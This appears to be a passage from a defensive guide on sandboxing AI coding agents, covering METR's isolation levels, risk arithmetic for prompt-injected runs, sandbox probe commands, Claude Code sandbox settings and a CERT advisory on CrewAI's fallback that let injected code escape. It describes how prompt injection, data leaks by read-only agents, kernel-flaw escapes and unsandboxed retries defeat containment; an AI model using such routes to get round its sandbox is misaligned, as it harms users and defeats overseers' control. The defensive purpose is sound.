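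A service that runs customers' code has the strongest reason to avoid a shared kernel, because code that escapes one customer's sandbox could expose all the others. METR has a similar problem because its test sandboxes share machines, so it uses gVisor or a microVM at `strict`, the stricter of its two isolation levels. A service running customers' code should also limit each customer's memory and never reuse a sandbox for another customer.

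None of METR's stronger sandboxes can give a program access to a GPU, so a test that needs one runs in an ordinary container, and only if someone explicitly allows it. To compensate for the weaker isolation, METR suggests blocking internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval or using dedicated machines. For a service with multiple customers, a dedicated machine is the best of these, because an escaped program won't find other customers' data there.

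### When a container isn't worth the cost

Del Rosario and colleagues consider a sandbox essential for generated code, but they argue that full containers may be "unnecessarily costly and slow" for low-risk actions such as extracting metadata and formatting summaries, particularly at scale. They suggest matching the isolation to the agent's role. A `CodeExecutor` agent would always run in a Docker-based sandbox, while a `ReportReader` might run directly on the host in read-only mode.

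Whether container start-up time matters depends on how many actions the agent performs. Wang and Zheng measured a quarter of a second for each Docker container start. At that rate, starting a new container for every action would add about 69 hours to a run of a million actions, but only five seconds a day for a developer whose agent performs 20 actions daily.

The objection is sound when a fixed program performs the action or the model has no tool that could do harm, but it doesn't cover every action labelled "reading". If a `ReportReader` can open any file on the host and load web pages, it can leak a key without writing anything. For the objection to hold, its read-only mode would have to limit it to one folder and leave it no way to send data out.

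Del Rosario and colleagues recommend a design called plan-then-execute, which makes such roles easier to rely on. The model plans every step before it reads any untrusted content, so the harness can give each step only the tools that the plan calls for. Most coding agents instead choose each action after reading the result of the last one. A run that begins by reading a report may therefore go on to execute code, unless the harness withholds the shell for the whole run.

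Strict isolation may also disrupt less work than people expect. METR says most of its test tasks run at its `strict` level without changes, and it reserves the looser level for tasks that can't. But METR has people who maintain this system for everyone else. A developer working alone has to set up the sandbox first, which may not be worth the time for a small job.

### The arithmetic for 200 documents

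The figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from any measurement. Suppose Ada's agent processes 200 documents in separate runs, and each document has a 0.5% chance of giving an attacker control of its run. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one is compromised is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In a virtual environment, a compromised run can do anything Ada's account can do, so the chance that the host is exposed is also 63%.

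Now suppose that Ada uses containers, and that a container fails to hold the attacker in 1% of compromised runs. The chance that a given document exposes the host is 0.005 × 0.01, or 0.00005. For all 200 documents, it is:

1 − 0.99995²⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

| Setting | Chance that the host is exposed | Chance that data and keys available to the run are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Main machine | 63% | 63% |
| Virtual environment | 63% | 63% |
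| Container | About 1% | 63% |

The container doesn't improve the last column, because the attacker doesn't need to escape it to use whatever Ada has put inside. She can limit the damage by leaving out keys and putting each document in its own container. The chance that at least one run is compromised would still be 63%, but the attacker would see one document on average instead of all 200.

A more resistant model lowers the risk, but a larger workload can raise it again. If the chance per document fell to 0.05%, the chance for 200 documents would fall to just under 10%. After 2,000 documents, it would be back at 63%.

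The assumption of independence may well be wrong. Two hundred pages from one website may all contain the same planted text, and text that misleads the model once will probably mislead it many times. Container failures can be linked too, because an attacker who finds a working kernel flaw can use it in every run on that kernel.

This matters most for large workloads. Suppose a company processes 20,000 documents, and about 100 of them compromise their runs. If each of those runs has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the company should expect about one escape. If instead there is a 1% chance that attackers have a working exploit for the company's kernel, there will probably be no escapes, but there could be about 100. The average is the same, but a company that could recover from one escape might not recover from 100.

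The 1% would also change over time. When the kernel flaw CVE-2026-31431 became public, the danger rose on every unpatched host at about the same time, no matter how many earlier runs had been safe.

### Five harmless checks

Calculations like these depend on the container having the limits Ada intended, and she can test those limits before she gives it any real data. The checks below are for the restrictive container from earlier, on a Linux host. Ada first saves a made-up word in `/home/ada/decoy.txt` and confirms that she can read it from her own terminal. She shouldn't use a real key as the decoy, because the harness may send whatever the check prints to the model's provider.

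She then runs each command in place of `python3 /input/extract.py`, leaving the other options unchanged. The memory check tries to allocate 3 GB, so she should save her work first in case the memory limit is missing.

| Check | Command | Expected result | What a wrong result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to the home directory | `touch /home/ada/sandbox-probe` | "No such file or directory" | If the file appears in Ada's home directory, the container can write there or the command ran on the host |
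| Read a decoy outside the inputs | `cat /home/ada/decoy.txt` | "No such file or directory" | If the word appears, the run can read her home directory; "Permission denied" suggests that the directory is visible and only file permissions protect it |
| Contact a host that isn't permitted | `python3 -c "import urllib.request as u; print(u.urlopen('https://example.com', timeout=10).status)"` | A connection or name-lookup error | If it prints `200`, the network is open or the allowlist is too broad |
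| List environment variables | `python3 -c "import os; print(sorted(os.environ))"` | Ordinary names such as `PATH` and `HOME` | A name such as `GH_TOKEN` suggests that a credential came in from her terminal or the image |
| Exceed the memory limit | `python3 -c "x = b'x' * (3 * 1024**3); print('no limit')"` | The kernel kills the program, and Docker returns exit code 137 | If it prints `no limit`, the limit is missing or above 3 GB |

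The command for environment variables prints only their names, so it doesn't reveal a token to the model's provider.

An error doesn't always mean the boundary works. The image `python:3-slim` doesn't include the download program `curl`, so a test with `curl` would fail even if the network were open. Ada should therefore run the network check once somewhere it should succeed. If the real run has an allowlist, she should also try a permitted site from inside the sandbox. METR notes that when someone leaves a necessary host off the list, its system shows no error of its own, and the only sign is failed connections during the run. These failures are easy to mistake for the agent's incompetence.

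An action that succeeds in a test can also be misleading. In a default Docker container, a program can write to its own home directory without touching Ada's. Inside gVisor, some kernel settings look dangerously open, but they belong to gVisor's imitation of Linux, and changing them doesn't affect the host. METR advises judging its escape tests by whether the program reached the host, and the same advice applies here.

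Once the agent is finished, Ada should repeat the same checks through its own tools. In Claude Code, commands that the user types at the `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to ask Claude to run the test commands, and to say no if Claude offers to retry them outside the sandbox. Ada should also ask Claude to open the decoy with its file-reading tool, because that tool follows different rules from the shell.

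Under Claude Code's default rules, the shell can read the decoy even when the sandbox is working. Blocked connections also look different in Claude Code. A program that uses its proxy may trigger an approval prompt or get a 403 error. On Linux, a program that ignores the proxy may report "Network is unreachable" or fail to look up the hostname.

The checks need to use the same approval settings as the real run. If the user turns off Claude Code's approval prompts, sandboxed commands can contact sites outside the allowlist unless `strictAllowlist` or a company-wide equivalent is on. So a network check that passes with the prompts on gives little assurance about an unattended run without them.

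These checks catch missing options, broad mounts and forgotten tokens. They do not test for exploitable kernel flaws, which are a less common problem. METR also recommends one small trial run before a large job, because its system rejects most unsuitable set-ups only when the run starts.

### When the sandbox fails to start

A set-up that passed its test may later have no working sandbox, for instance because Docker has crashed. Some tools then run the code anyway. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) describes such a case in CrewAI, a toolkit for building groups of agents. One of its tools was supposed to run Python in a Docker container, but when it couldn't reach Docker, it switched to a restricted Python environment that blocked a list of modules. The list was incomplete, so code could get past the restrictions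 and take control of the machine. An attacker could trigger this with a prompt injection.

CrewAI replied that its documentation described the fallback and that the tool checked for Docker before each execution. But when the check failed, the tool ran the code with weaker isolation instead of stopping. CrewAI acknowledged that users might expect Docker's isolation throughout and that the tool switched without notifying them. By May 2026, CrewAI had removed the tool, including the Docker version, and was directing developers to external sandboxes.

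Claude Code's shell sandbox is off by default and, as mentioned earlier, Claude Code runs commands without it if it can't start. Anthropic gives these settings for companies that want to make this an error, and a single developer can use them too:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The first setting turns the sandbox on. The other two, described earlier, rule out starting without it and retrying blocked commands outside it.

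Where Ada saves these settings matters because an unknown repository can contain its own Claude Code settings, including a list of commands to run unsandboxed. If she puts hers in her personal settings file, the repository can't turn retries back on, but its list of exempt commands still applies. She can instead save them as `strict.json` in her home directory and start Claude Code like this:

```
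claude --settings ~/strict.json
```

According to Anthropic, Claude Code then ignores repository settings that loosen the sandbox. This requires version 2.1.285 or later.

Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime is safer when it can't find its usual settings file, because it starts with no network access and allows writing only to a few folders. But any rules Ada wrote to hide files would be missing, and Anthropic warns that a clean start doesn't prove the settings loaded. If she names the file with `--settings` and it doesn't exist, the runtime won't start.

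METR's system goes further and won't run a task at its `strict` level unless it can apply every control. At both levels, it also rejects the `local` option in Inspect, AISI's testing software. `local` is listed as a sandbox, but it would run the agent's commands with access to the files and credentials of the program that manages the test. METR provides no way to turn `local` back on, and its system disables the option again during the run in case a later change selects it.

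Ada can follow the same principle in her own harness by giving it no code that runs the model's commands on the host. She can also have it test the sandbox at the start of every run. In this Python example, `sandbox` is a list containing the restrictive Docker command up to and including the image name:

```python
import subprocess

probe = subprocess.run(sandbox + ["test", "!", "-e", "/home/ada"])
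if probe.returncode != 0:
    raise SystemExit("The sandbox is missing or exposes /home/ada.")
```

The probe succeeds only if it can't find Ada's home directory. If Docker isn't running, the `docker` command returns an error and the harness stops. If a programming mistake leaves `sandbox` empty, the probe runs on the host and finds the directory, and the harness stops. The probe doesn't detect a home directory mounted under another name, so Ada still needs the longer set of checks whenever she changes the mounts. The harness should use the same `sandbox` list for every later command. Then, if Docker crashes during the run, the next command fails instead of running on her main machine.
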